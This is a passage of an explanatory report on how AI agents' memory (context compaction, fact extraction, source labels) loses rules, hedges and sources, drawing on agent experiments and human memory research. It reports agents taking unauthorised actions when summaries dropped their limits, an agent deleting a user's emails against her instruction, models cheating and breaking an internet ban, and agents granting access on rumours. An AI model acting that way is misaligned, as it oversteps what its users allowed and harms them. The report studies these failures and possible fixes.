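In one of the later scenarios, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a production system but wait for the release owner's approval before restoring it. When the summary included the goal and the version to restore but omitted the need for approval, every agent went ahead without approval. Across four such jobs, agents took unauthorised actions that had a real effect in the simulation in 87% of runs when the summary omitted their limits, and in none when it included them.

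The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so these figures show what can happen when a rule is missing, not how often summaries drop one. They also suggest that shortening the history does little harm in itself, as long as the summary keeps the rules.

The small percentages from Salle and colleagues shouldn't be too reassuring either, because they are rates per rule and per compaction, and the 60 runs included 1,660 compactions. Agents broke the ban on internet access 26 times, 23 of them when the latest summary had omitted that rule. It is hard to say how many of those 23 violations the omission caused, because the GPT models' summaries left out most rules nearly all the time. Compaction explains very little of Claude Opus 4.6's cheating, because in 10 of the 12 runs in which it cheated, it had already done so before the first compaction.

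An agent that only writes code in a closed test environment can therefore run for hours without its rules and with no visible effect. Losing the rules was riskier for Yue's agent, which had a full inbox and could delete email from it.

### Carrying the rule outside the summary

Hospitals have a similar problem when nurses hand over patients between shifts. In *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover*, Pothier and colleagues (2005) passed information about 12 simulated patients through five consecutive handovers. When nurses only talked, all the information was lost after three handovers. When they took notes, 31% remained after five, equivalent to keeping about 79% each time. When they talked and handed over a typed sheet, very little was lost.

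The nurse handover study was a small pilot, and it measured what nurses passed on rather than how they treated patients. Nurses without notes also had to rely on memory, as Bartlett's participants did. But the typed sheet worked because nobody had to reproduce its contents at each handover, and that reason applies to agents too.

Pinning keeps an agent's rules in a separate list that is left out of compaction. The software adds this list word for word to the context after every summary. In Chen's experiment, this brought violations back to zero in all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious, since they carried out 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague or spending less than the limit. They also followed the relevant rule when Chen pinned it among 15 others.

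Some rules already have this protection. Many tools exclude the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, from summarisation. Chen put the same rule in different places before compaction and found that violations did not increase when it was in the system message. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user in conversation and by 45 when it was a memory entry. A rule in Claude Code's main instruction file is also protected, but Yue had typed her rule into the chat.

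The software has to recognise such a rule before it can pin it. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any rule into a register, which the software attached to the summary. The register held 90% to 95% of the rules. In a test where the agent chose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, correct choices rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Asking the summariser itself to look for rules worked less well, and it still kept fewer than 40% of them on the long joined-up chats.

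Their extractor reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened. Chen notes that pinning also can't cover a rule that nobody has stated in a form the software could quote. Keeping a rule visible doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it either, since 13 sessions had deletions after a reminder.

If a user withdraws a rule, the software has to delete the pinned copy, and it needs a reliable way to confirm that the request came from the user. Chen regards this confirmation as the main unsolved problem, because anything that can add text to the conversation can imitate the user.

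Even a permanent rule can depend on facts that the software doesn't pin. Yue's instruction was to wait "until I tell you to". Pinning would have preserved those words, but the agent would still have relied on the summary to know whether she had given the go-ahead. If the agent had suggested deleting 200 emails and the summary had recorded this suggestion as a decision, the agent could have read the pinned rule, concluded that Yue had already agreed, and emptied the inbox.

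## Losing track of where a memory came from

If Yue's agent had read its own suggestion as her decision, it would have remembered the right emails but been mistaken about who was speaking. This would have been a failure of what psychologists call source monitoring, which means judging where a remembered item came from, including who said it and whether the person saw, inferred or imagined it. Psychologists have studied these mistakes in people in detail, and the results lead to a fairly specific prediction about agents that keep all their notes in one kind of prose.

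### How people work out a source

The standard account is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). It holds that people usually infer a memory's origin from what the memory is like, because memories carry no labels stating where they came from. *Monitoring what is real* lists the kinds of clues people use: details of time and place, sights and sounds, meaning and emotion, and traces of their own reasoning. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

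Reality monitoring, which Johnson and Raye described in 1981, is the special case of deciding whether something happened or was only imagined. On average, memories of real events contain more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined ones contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. These differences are only averages, so they can mislead. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to say they had seen an imagined object if it resembled one they had seen. The more such objects they had seen, the more mistakes they made.

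Naming a source also takes more information than recognising an item, as Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* (2024). A person can therefore be sure they have come across a claim before but have no idea where. They may then choose whichever source seems plausible, which works well except when a source does something unexpected. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, someone decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics.

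Bayes' rule gives a rough way to write all this down:

P(source | qualities) ∝ P(qualities | source) × P(source)

The first term on the right is how typical the memory's qualities are of a given source, and the second is how likely that source was to begin with. If memories from every source have the same qualities, the first term is the same for all of them, so the answer depends only on the second and the person is guessing from general knowledge. Less extreme similarity also makes sources harder to tell apart, and *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* lists it among the known causes of poor source memory.

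### Stealing ideas and giving them away

Brown and Murphy (1989) designed the standard experiment on unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia. People in a group take turns naming members of a category. Later, each person tries to recall only their own answers, and then to think of others that nobody gave. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), participants claimed other people's ideas as their own in 3% to 9% of cases. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) reports substantially more plagiarism when people had taken turns with a computer to find words in puzzles.

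Brown and Murphy made participants recall as many answers as they had originally given, so some of the errors may have been guesses made to reach that number. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, dropped this requirement and also looked for the opposite mistake, crediting one's own answers to someone else. In one experiment, pairs of people took turns naming fruits, sports, furniture and so on. Each person later wrote everything they could recall in two columns, one for their own answers and one for their partner's.

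| Of the answers that people recalled | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers in the partner's column | 6.3% | 17.2% |
| Partner's answers in their own column | 9.4% | 22.1% |

With only 19 people, the difference between the two directions wasn't statistically reliable, but the increase over the week was. So people credit their own ideas to others as well as claiming other people's. When they wrote down a word that neither person had said, they more often put it in the partner's column. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. If a memory has no obvious sign that they thought it up themselves, people tend to assume it came from somebody else.

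Some of that tendency may be sensible guessing. Hollins and colleagues point out that in earlier group experiments each person had produced only a minority of the ideas, so "somebody else" was the best guess for any idea whose source they had forgotten. The balance between stealing ideas and giving them away shifted with the size of the group, which is consistent with the second term in the formula.

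The experiments closest to an agent's situation are about rewriting. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had students in groups of four think up new uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. The students then wrote down three ways to improve some of the ideas, only imagined others, and ignored the rest. A week later they tried to recall their own ideas and were told not to guess. On average, each student wrongly claimed 0.26 of the other students' ideas that they had ignored, 0.50 of those they had imagined, and about 1.36 of those in each set they had improved. In a second experiment, on ideas for improving student life, the corresponding averages were 0.62, 0.66 and 1.59.

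The effect was the same whether the students had improved an idea for their own use or for an older person's, so personal relevance doesn't explain it. Extra detail doesn't seem to explain it either, because in an earlier study by the same researchers, people who imagined ideas that somebody else had already improved did not claim them more often. Perfect and Stark think improving an idea leaves much the same mental traces as inventing it, and people later mistake one for the other. Paying people to avoid the mistake did not get rid of it.

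### Imagining an event, and being asked where it came from

Imagining an event can also make it seem more real. Garry, Manning and colleagues (1996) asked people how confident they were that certain events had happened to them in childhood, had them imagine some of those events, and then asked again. Their confidence rose for the events they had imagined. University of Washington Magazine's *‘Imagination inflation’ makes childhood events seem real, study finds* describes what appears to be the same study. The list had 40 events, and two weeks later people imagined some they had said did not happen, such as falling and breaking a window. A higher confidence rating is weaker evidence than a detailed false memory would be, since someone can think an event more likely without remembering it.

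People make fewer source errors if the test makes them think about sources. In studies like the experiment with slides of a crime, researchers have people read a misleading account of an event, then often ask only whether each detail was in the event itself. When Lindsay and Johnson (1989) instead asked people to choose among possible sources, the misleading account no longer had an effect. The thesis *And that's the way it was?* points out that Lindsay and Johnson's participants read the account straight after the event, whereas a real witness may testify years later.

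*Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reported a similar result with 128 people. Everyone looked at a picture and described it, and then half read an accurate text about it and half a misleading one. On a yes/no test, the misled group more often said that things from the text had been in the picture, but this difference disappeared on a test that asked for the source of each item. The misled people evidently had some usable information about sources, but a yes/no question let them answer from familiarity alone.

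Recalling material doesn't always help people remember where it came from. *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* reports that an extra memory test helped people tell sources apart when each item had only one source, but increased confusion when some items had appeared in several. Facts in an agent's memory often appear in several sources, because the agent repeats what the user says in its plans, emails and notes.

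### What this predicts for an agent's notes

An agent's raw record normally shows whether each message came from the user, the model or a tool. Even without those labels, a reader could often tell, because users make typing errors and change the subject, and tools return error codes and tables. A summary rewrites everything in one style, which removes the labels and most of these clues.

Suppose the project assistant hears from Dana that the client will come to the review. A calendar tool reports that Room B is free on 12 March, and the assistant infers that the client will want a printed agenda. Its notes then read: "Review on 12 March in Room B. The client will attend and wants a printed agenda." The assistant can check the room in the calendar and ask Dana about the client, but the notes don't show that it only inferred the client's wish for a printed agenda.

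In terms of the formula, the qualities of the text no longer separate the sources, so the model has to rely on how common each source usually is. If 80% of the facts in a set of notes came from the user, a model that always answers "the user" will be right 80% of the time, but wrong about every guess of its own that is in the notes. Content still helps a little, since a memory address almost certainly came from a tool. But the agent's inferences about what a client wants are likely to resemble what a user would say about the client.

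Once a rewrite drops the source of a fact, that source is as hard to recover as a lost date. Memory systems that rewrite more are therefore likely to lose more sources, and to keep facts better than their sources.

### Testing six memory systems

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) presents a test called MEMPROBE that covers both. It consists of 56 invented histories, or episodes, averaging about 22 sessions each. An episode first establishes a fact, such as a project's deadline or a program's port number. After some unrelated conversation, something challenges the fact. The challenge may be a real correction from the user, or it may be a rumour, an out-of-date tool result or an unfounded statement by the assistant.

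Each memory system started every episode empty and received the sessions in order. For every system, Gemini 3 Flash then answered four questions per episode using only what the system retrieved. Some questions were about the current or earlier value of the fact. Others were about who or what had introduced a value, or whether a competing value had come up, where it came from and whether it applied. The paper combines the results on sources and on the status of competing values into one score called source fidelity.

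The table shows that score beside the systems' accuracy on earlier values. Ding and Wu sorted the errors on the source questions by hand, and the last two columns count only those errors.

| What the model answered from | Earlier values correct | Source fidelity | Errors: source missing from the retrieved text | Errors: source present but misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 71% | 17.7% | 20 | 7 |
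| MemoryOS | 89% | 33.9% | 13 | 9 |
| Graphiti (Zep) | 96% | 41.9% | 11 | 8 |
| LangMem | 68% | 46.8% | 10 | 9 |
| Cognee | 96% | 64.5% | 1 | 9 |
| A-MEM | 100% | 64.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Simple search over the raw sessions | 75% | 64.5% | – | – |
| The full history | 100% | 66.1% | – | – |

Every system did worse on sources than on earlier values. The percentages imply that source fidelity was tested with 62 questions, so the best two systems were only one question behind the full history. Small differences between systems therefore mean little, but the gap between 17.7% and 64.5% is far too large to dismiss.

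Simple search over the raw sessions had an overall accuracy of 68.3%, close to LangMem's 65.2%, but its source fidelity was almost 18 points higher. LangMem extracts and merges facts, while the search returned sessions unchanged. Ding and Wu conclude that systems which aggressively extract, merge or rewrite tend to obscure where information came from. This fits the prediction, although the systems differ in many other ways and nobody varied only the amount of rewriting.

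In a second set of 40 episodes, with new kinds of fact and a different model answering, A-MEM again ranked highest and Mem0 lowest. Source accuracy was again well below accuracy on current values for every system.

### Sources that never reached the reader

An agent may get a source wrong because its memory system lost it, in which case no model could answer correctly, or because the model misread a source that was in the retrieved text. A researcher can tell which happened by reading that text. This is harder to tell with people, because an ordinary memory test can't distinguish a source that someone never stored from one they can't retrieve. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, therefore designed a test that makes stored source information easier to retrieve.

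When Ding and Wu did this, they found six to nine misreadings per system, but anywhere from one to 20 missing sources. Mem0 made 19 more errors on source questions than A-MEM did, and missing sources accounted for 18 of them. A better model reading the same retrieved text could therefore have closed very little of that gap.

The paper calls the missing sources "storage-side" losses, which is slightly too strong, because the label covers any source absent from the retrieved text, including one that the system stored but failed to find. Some of Mem0's losses probably aren't specific to sources. It often missed genuine updates altogether, and a system with no record of a correction can't identify who made it. LangMem more clearly lost the source but kept the fact, since it supported the right current value 80.4% of the time.

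The misreadings match the results with the full history. Given every session, Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.5% on source questions, missing nine of 34. So about nine errors seem to come from the reader regardless of the memory system. The often-quoted 66.1% is lower because it also covers questions about the status of competing values.

The difficulty of the source questions depends heavily on which model answers them and how the answers are scored. With the full history, GPT-5.4 scored 76.5% and Qwen3-32B, an older open-weight model, scored only 41.2%. In a separate validation run, the full-history score was 97.1%. The scoring scheme behind the two lower figures required answers to match structured fields, which may account for part of the difference. The ranking of the memory systems hardly changed when Qwen3-32B answered the questions instead, so it is more reliable than any claim about how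 often a model with complete evidence will get a source wrong.

### Can a model recognise its own words?

An agent's most important source judgement is whether a statement came from the user or from itself. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested this by adapting an experiment on people. They either gave a model two related words and told it to copy the second, or gave it one word and told it to supply the second. The model then had to say whether the second word was external (provided) or internal (its own), and how confident it was.

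The experiments used six open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families, all much less capable than the best current models. In the first experiment, each model copied or invented a word, then immediately judged whether the word was its own. All six recognised their own words every time, but their accuracy on the words provided to them ranged from about 50% to 100%.

Many of the errors on provided words began when the model failed to copy the word. Gemma 3 12B, one of the smallest models, failed to reproduce the provided word in 63% of trials when it had to do everything in one reply. If a model has replaced the word with one of its own, the question of where "the word" came from no longer has a clear answer. Splitting the task over several turns cut this model's copying failures to 10%, but it then judged the source of correctly copied words correctly only 53.5% of the time.

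The second experiment put a delay between producing a word and judging it. The model worked through 10 or 20 pairs, half of them provided and half its own, and then, in the same conversation, answered questions about their sources. Each combination of model, length and feedback had 200 runs.

| Average across the six models | Provided words judged correctly | Own words judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
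| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| Told after each answer whether it was right | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Without feedback, the models attributed most of their own words to the outside source. People make the same kind of error on similar material, and Ranjan and colleagues interpret the models' higher accuracy on provided words as support for Johnson and Raye's theory. A simpler explanation is that the models tended to answer "external" when they couldn't tell. Their accuracy on their own words and on provided words averaged 57.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. One version of Gemma 3 27B called all its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Signal detection analysis, which separates the ability to tell the sources apart from a preference for one answer, also showed that most of the models could barely tell them apart.

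Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ score of 2.0 for 10 pairs and 1.6 for 20. d′ measures how well a model tells the sources apart, and 0 means no ability. A score of 2.0 is equivalent to about 84% correct for a model that doesn't favour either answer. Llama 4 has more parameters in total but did no better than some smaller models, so size alone does not guarantee good source monitoring.

Feedback did not reduce errors overall. The two figures in the second row average 56.6%, slightly lower than without feedback. Llama 3.3 became more accurate, but Gemma 3 12B began to give the opposite of the right answer more often than not. With feedback, models also failed more often to copy provided words. This goes against the prediction that accurate feedback should protect memory, though being told "wrong" is much less informative than being told the right answer.

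In the delayed test, models were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence was not a useful warning of errors. An agent that says it is sure the user approved something may therefore be no more reliable than one that expresses doubt.

These errors are surprising because nothing had rewritten the conversation. If it was all still in the context window, a text search would have answered every question, because only the provided words appeared in the incoming messages. But the researchers left the context length at the software's default. If the longer conversations went over that limit, the software would probably have dropped the earliest pairs, and the models could not have looked them up. Word pairs are also much more alike than a real user's requests and a tool's output, so an agent with a full log may do considerably better.

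### Exact labels and several sources

People have to infer where their memories came from. An agent's software can record exactly where each message came from when it arrives, without any judgement by the model. It can then keep that label with the text through later rewrites, as a typed sheet carries patient details between shifts. Nobody could attach such labels to the memories of the students who improved each other's ideas for a brick. The human experiments therefore best predict what happens in systems that discard the labels, and Ding and Wu found that some widely used systems lose most of this source information.

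A stored source helps little if the model can't find it. When Ding and Wu gave Gemini 3 Flash only the relevant sessions instead of the full history, its source fidelity rose from 66.1% to 75.8%, or by six questions out of 62. It still got nearly a quarter of the questions wrong, but the gain suggests that part of the difficulty with the full history was finding the right passage.

It is easy to ask an agent explicitly for a source, as Lindsay and Johnson asked their participants, but those participants still had memories to consult. The assistant that invented the printed agenda would have only its notes, which put the invention and Dana's remark in the same sentence. Source labels also become harder to interpret once a fact has several sources. Software could correctly label Dana's remark about 14 March, the assistant's note of it and the email to the supplier, but a model that counted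 them would still find three sources for one person's guess.

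## How a tentative remark is stored as a fact

If Dana says the deadline "may" move to 14 March, an agent can lose the word "may" the first time a model turns the conversation into a memory entry. A source label would show that the date came from Dana, but not that she had only said the deadline might move.

### What fact extraction is for

Many persistent stores keep facts that a model has extracted from a conversation instead of what people said. This step is called fact extraction. For one test in *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) used a typical default prompt, an instruction to extract "durable facts" as "short standalone statements" that a later agent can rely on.

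If a prompt asks a model to save durable facts that later agents can rely on, "Dana thinks the deadline may move to 14 March" doesn't qualify, because Dana may know more tomorrow. The model can leave the remark out, store it as uncertain, or rewrite it as the kind of fact the prompt asks for, such as "The deadline is 14 March."

The rewriting is often harmless. In LangChain's *Memory API Reference*, the documentation for the LangMem library, "I prefer dark mode in all my apps" becomes "User prefers dark mode for all applications". The user was sure, so the new wording loses nothing important.

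Kwon (2026) points out in *Explicit, Not Longer* that developers also tune memory systems for short entries, fast searches and correct answers. Hedges, speakers, dates and conditions take up space and seldom change the answer to a test question. For example, if Dana says the deadline will move "if the client signs late", an entry with only the new date still gives the expected answer to "What date did Dana mention?"

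Models drop qualifications in other kinds of summary too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) took 100 medical articles and compared summaries by three chatbots, all now old, with summaries written by people. The chatbots' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion, such as a claim about patients in general where the article described the patients in one trial.

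### What the stores wrote

Kwon's main experiment is about an invented employee, Alice, whose real clearance on a computer system is "viewer". Somebody mentions in passing that she has become an admin. Later, an access-control agent uses the stored memory to decide which of her requests to grant. In one version, the remark "Alice made admin last Friday" comes in the middle of a complaint about a coffee machine. Mem0 stored it as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

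Mem0 and LangMem each rewrote the tentative remark as a plain statement of fact in all ten of their trials, while a store that kept each message word for word never did. When Kwon ran Mem0 with four different extraction models, each model turned at least four of five remarks into plain statements of fact.

These results are weaker than they look, because none of the remarks contained a "probably" or a "may". "Alice made admin last Friday", for example, expresses no doubt. Kwon counted a failure when the entry had no word such as "said", "noted" or "user:", and the word-for-word store puts "user:" in front of every message, so it could not fail this test. The comparison of extraction models counted entries that expressed no doubt, so an exact copy of the original remark would probably have counted too. The experiment shows that both products drop the speaker and make a casual remark read like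 a personnel record, but it can't show whether they also drop words such as "may".

Two smaller tests did use real hedges. Kwon tested Zep, a product that stores facts as links between people and things, on remarks about 12 invented people. Zep turned "rumor has it" remarks into definite facts in 11 of 12 cases, but never did so with "probably an admin". It also kept the original message alongside the new fact.

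Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, then gave an unmodified copy of Mem0 ten pieces of hedged hearsay. Mem0 stored nothing for two of them, and an automatic checker flagged five of the other eight entries. That count is rough, since the checker also wrongly flagged one of five confident statements, and the 95% interval runs from 31% to 86%. In the clearest failure, Mem0 received "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". It recorded as fact that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026" and now had access, though nobody had mentioned a date. The full entry is six words longer than the rumour, so a need to save space can't explain the missing hedge.

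How often this happens seems to depend on the agent's input. Kwon had a model write memories from emails at Enron, the energy company, and judged 94 of the memories without seeing the checker's verdicts. Of those, 29 would have misled a later reader, but only two because they left out a doubt, who was speaking, or a limit on the claim. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, one memory described two people as colleagues in the logistics department, but the email had only asked the pair of them if that department could produce a report.

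In a set of conversations Kwon built to contain hearsay, by contrast, 11 of 20 faulty memories (55%) had lost this kind of information. *Explicit, Not Longer* wrongly gives that figure as a share of all the memories written. Kwon was the only judge of the emails and gave the same label 70% of the time on a second pass. Lost doubt is therefore probably a bigger problem for an assistant that sits in on Dana's meetings, where people discuss half-made plans, than for one that files routine business email.

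### What an agent does with a "probably"

Losing a hedge matters only if the hedge would have changed what the agent did. Kwon tested this by putting different versions of the false claim directly into the agent's prompt. Given "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. Given that she was "probably" an admin, the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%.

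"Reportedly" had much less effect. Four of the five models granted as many requests as they did with the flat statement. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B gave reasons for granting a request, they never treated the word as a sign of doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the doubt in 18 of 19 cases and granted access anyway. The stronger GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests across several kinds of hearsay wording, so newer models may be better at handling hearsay.

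### A role that was true once

An agent can make the same mistake even when nobody has told it anything false. In another of Kwon's tests, a user correctly said early in a long session that Alice had become an admin, but she later went back to being a viewer. When the user mentioned this change in the same session, both Mem0 and LangMem recorded it, and an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened where the agent couldn't see it, both products kept the old role, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

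Each rate comes from four invented sessions with four requests each. Kwon didn't run the word-for-word store in this test, but an exact copy of the remark would have been just as out of date, so most of the failure probably comes from missing the news about Alice rather than from how the store worded the old fact.

Rewriting can make this worse by hiding how old a fact is. Mem0's entry included an approximate date, so Kwon's claim that the stored fact has no trace of its age isn't quite right. The date in LangMem's entry was "last week", which is worse than no date once a month has passed.

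Even when the agent receives a correction, it may not use it. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) announced a version that only adds facts, because overwriting them had sometimes erased useful detail. According to Mem0's documentation, the old fact now stays beside the new one, and the search is supposed to rank the current one higher. But in Mem0's own tests on histories of a million tokens, the new version scored lowest on resolving contradictions, at 35.7 out of 100.

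### Suggestions that become the user's wishes

An assistant's own suggestion can also enter memory as something settled. For *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. In one scenario, the assistant says it will accept invitations from now on whenever the user's calendar is free. The user agrees in one version of the conversation. In another, the user ignores the proposal and asks, "How do I get grass stains out of jeans?"

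Months later in the simulated history, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The agent should accept at once only if the user agreed to the arrangement. Otherwise, it should ask first. In other versions, the assistant never proposes the arrangement, the user changes it later, or the user limits it to invitations from friends in a painting class.

The researchers put two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, through 18 sessions of such conversations and then inspected what the agents had stored. Hermes reviews each session afterwards and updates its memory files, while OpenJarvis extracts facts about the user after every turn. Each agent ran with two models.

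| Agent and model | Accepted proposals that it stored | Ignored proposals that it stored | Share of those ignored proposals recorded as confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 89% | 65% | 97% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 62% | 22% | 86% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 41% | 98% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 28% | 29% | 100% |

The paper's main figure, 86% to 100%, covers only the ignored proposals that reached memory. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all ignored proposals that ended up as confirmed information or facts about the user, between 19% and 63%. OpenJarvis stored ignored proposals about as often as accepted ones, so the user's reply seems to have made no difference. Hermes stored ignored proposals less often, but nearly always recorded the ones it stored as settled.

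The agents also dropped conditions. When OpenJarvis stored an arrangement that a user had limited, it kept the limit in only 4% to 11% of cases. Hermes kept it in 59% to 73%.

Turning memory on made the agents carry out ignored proposals 4 to 14 percentage points more often and ask for unnecessary confirmation 6 to 24 points less often. No combination of agent and model handled both the accepted and the ignored version of a scenario correctly in more than 21% of pairs.

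The evidence that the false entries caused the extra actions is weaker. Hermes with Qwen took the proposed action 24 points more often after an ignored proposal than when there had been no proposal. In the other three combinations, the difference was 3 points or less in either direction. Perhaps having more general information about the user made those agents more likely to act.

In one case from Chen and colleagues' separate tests of memory systems, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem stored "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions". When the user later wanted another audiobook, all four models tested followed this supposed preference without asking, and Qwen's reply included the phrase "per your preference".

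A perfect record would not have been enough, because even when the models could see the full conversation, they got both versions right in only 3% to 14% of pairs.

The design of these products makes such entries more likely. LangChain advertises that LangMem can identify "implicit preferences", and Mem0 now stores what the agent says, including its recommendations, "with equal weight". That is sensible for a statement like "I've booked your flight for March 3", which Mem0's old version often ignored, but a recommendation isn't evidence about the user until the user accepts it.

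Users rarely accept a proposal explicitly. In a sample of 395 proposals from real chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users explicitly accepted 7%, went along with 41% without saying so, and ignored 24%. An agent that always waited for an explicit yes would be tiresome, but an agent could at least record unanswered proposals as "suggested, no answer".

### How people become surer than the evidence allows

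The closest human parallel is the sleeper effect. People at first discount a persuasive message that comes with a reason to doubt it, such as a warning label. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* explains that over time people stop connecting the message with the reason for doubt, so the message becomes more convincing. *The continued influence effect and situation models* cites Kumkale and Albarracín's 2004 review for a similar point, that people's judgements stop reflecting a source's credibility after a delay.

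In people, the link between a claim and the doubt attached to it weakens gradually, but a memory system can remove the doubt in a single write, storing Dana's date without her "may" seconds after she has spoken.

The evidence on witnesses is a looser match. Shaw reported in 1996 that repeated questioning can make witnesses more confident without making them more accurate. In *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, repeated recall significantly raised confidence only in incorrect memories, and by a small amount, about a quarter of a standard deviation. However, *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* found that confidence remained strongly related to accuracy when witnesses viewed more than one lineup.

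The confidence in an agent's notes lies in their wording, unlike a witness's confidence, which is a feeling about a memory. Rewriting can make the notes sound less confident as well as more. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, the most tentative texts became more assertive, but the most assertive ones became less so.

The illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement seem truer to people, is only an analogy for what happens in an agent's memory. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues (1977), in which people rated the same kinds of statement several times over a few weeks. They judged repeated statements more valid than new ones, whether or not they were true. Later studies found the same with fake news headlines, and even with statements that people knew to be wrong. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for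 an illusory truth effect* draws on about 360 measurements, with delays from none to a few months. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports that perceived truth kept rising with up to 27 repetitions.

The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem true is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Repetition changes the person's belief but leaves the statement intact, whereas a single write to an agent's memory can change the statement itself. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes another explanation that is closer to what happens in an agent's memory, in which people forget where they encountered a statement and attribute it to a more reliable source.

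### Keeping the speaker's words

The simplest fix is to store "Dana thinks the deadline may move to 14 March" as she said it, with the date of the meeting. That takes nine words plus a date, while "Deadline: 14 March" takes three.

Kwon tested a milder version that still extracts facts but adds an instruction to keep any hedge or attribution. With hedged hearsay, this cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%, and the model still captured the claim in all five cases. Confident statements stayed confident, and the agent acted on them as before. However, the agent referred 70% of the requests based on hearsay to a person, up from 35%. That is the right response to a rumour, but it gives people more questions to handle.

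Keeping whole conversations word for word gives the model more to read. Mem0 says its search gives the model under 7,000 tokens per question, compared with 25,000 or more for the full history. An agent can search the original messages instead of reading all of them, but a message such as "it might slip to the 14th" is hard to understand without the ones before it, a problem that standalone statements avoid.

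Keeping the exact wording also helps only if the words express doubt and the model heeds it. In the test with Alice's supposed promotion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted no requests when it used the word-for-word store. The other four models wrongly granted 72% of requests with that store, the same as with Mem0.

Later compression can remove a doubt that the first entry kept. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon put the source and the doubt in brackets after each of 60 claims and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compress eight notes into 25 words. The model kept the claim with its doubt in 21% of cases, kept the claim as a bare fact in 28%, and dropped it in the rest. Putting the doubt in a labelled field raised the first figure to 44%. In an earlier trial with looser limits, the strongest model kept the doubt every time in either format. An agent that quotes Dana exactly therefore has to keep the quotation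 out of later rewrites, as it would a pinned rule, or her "may" could be lost the next time the notes are shortened.

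## How an agent's own errors come back as evidence

Once the project assistant's record of Dana's remark has lost the word "may", the assistant's own answers start to support the date. A colleague asks when the deadline is, the assistant answers from its entry "Deadline: 14 March", and the software stores the answer. When a supplier asks a week later, the search returns both the entry and the earlier answer, and the assistant's reply becomes a third record.

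The assistant would be wrong to count these as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose there are two possible dates, equally likely at first, and a remark like Dana's is right four times in five. Her remark makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of 14 March. Three independent remarks would make them 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But two of the three records are copies, which the assistant would have written whether or not Dana was right, so the odds are still 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

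Some memory stores also make an entry easier to find each time the agent retrieves it. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation in which language models played the residents of a small town, ranked memories partly by how recently the agent had retrieved them. This resembles the testing effect in people, in which recalling something makes it easier to recall later.

### False goals in a Pokémon game

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a loop of this kind in an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue. The software summarised and cleared the agent's history every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of goals.

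At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants tea instead. The model mixed up the versions and spent many hours looking for tea, which doesn't exist in Blue.

That mistake came from the model's training, but a false belief can last much longer once it is in the agent's notes. Google calls it "context poisoning" when misinformation about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. The agent could take a very long time to undo this, and meanwhile it pursued impossible goals. In one example, it planned to enter and leave a house in the hope that a guard would move.

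Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations. This reviewer read the same context as the first instance, and Google reports that it caused some of the fixations itself. Changing the prompt worked better. In a second run, the prompt told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, and the agent avoided several of the earlier mistakes. Google gives no count of how often context poisoning happened, so the report shows only that it can happen.

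### The copy function

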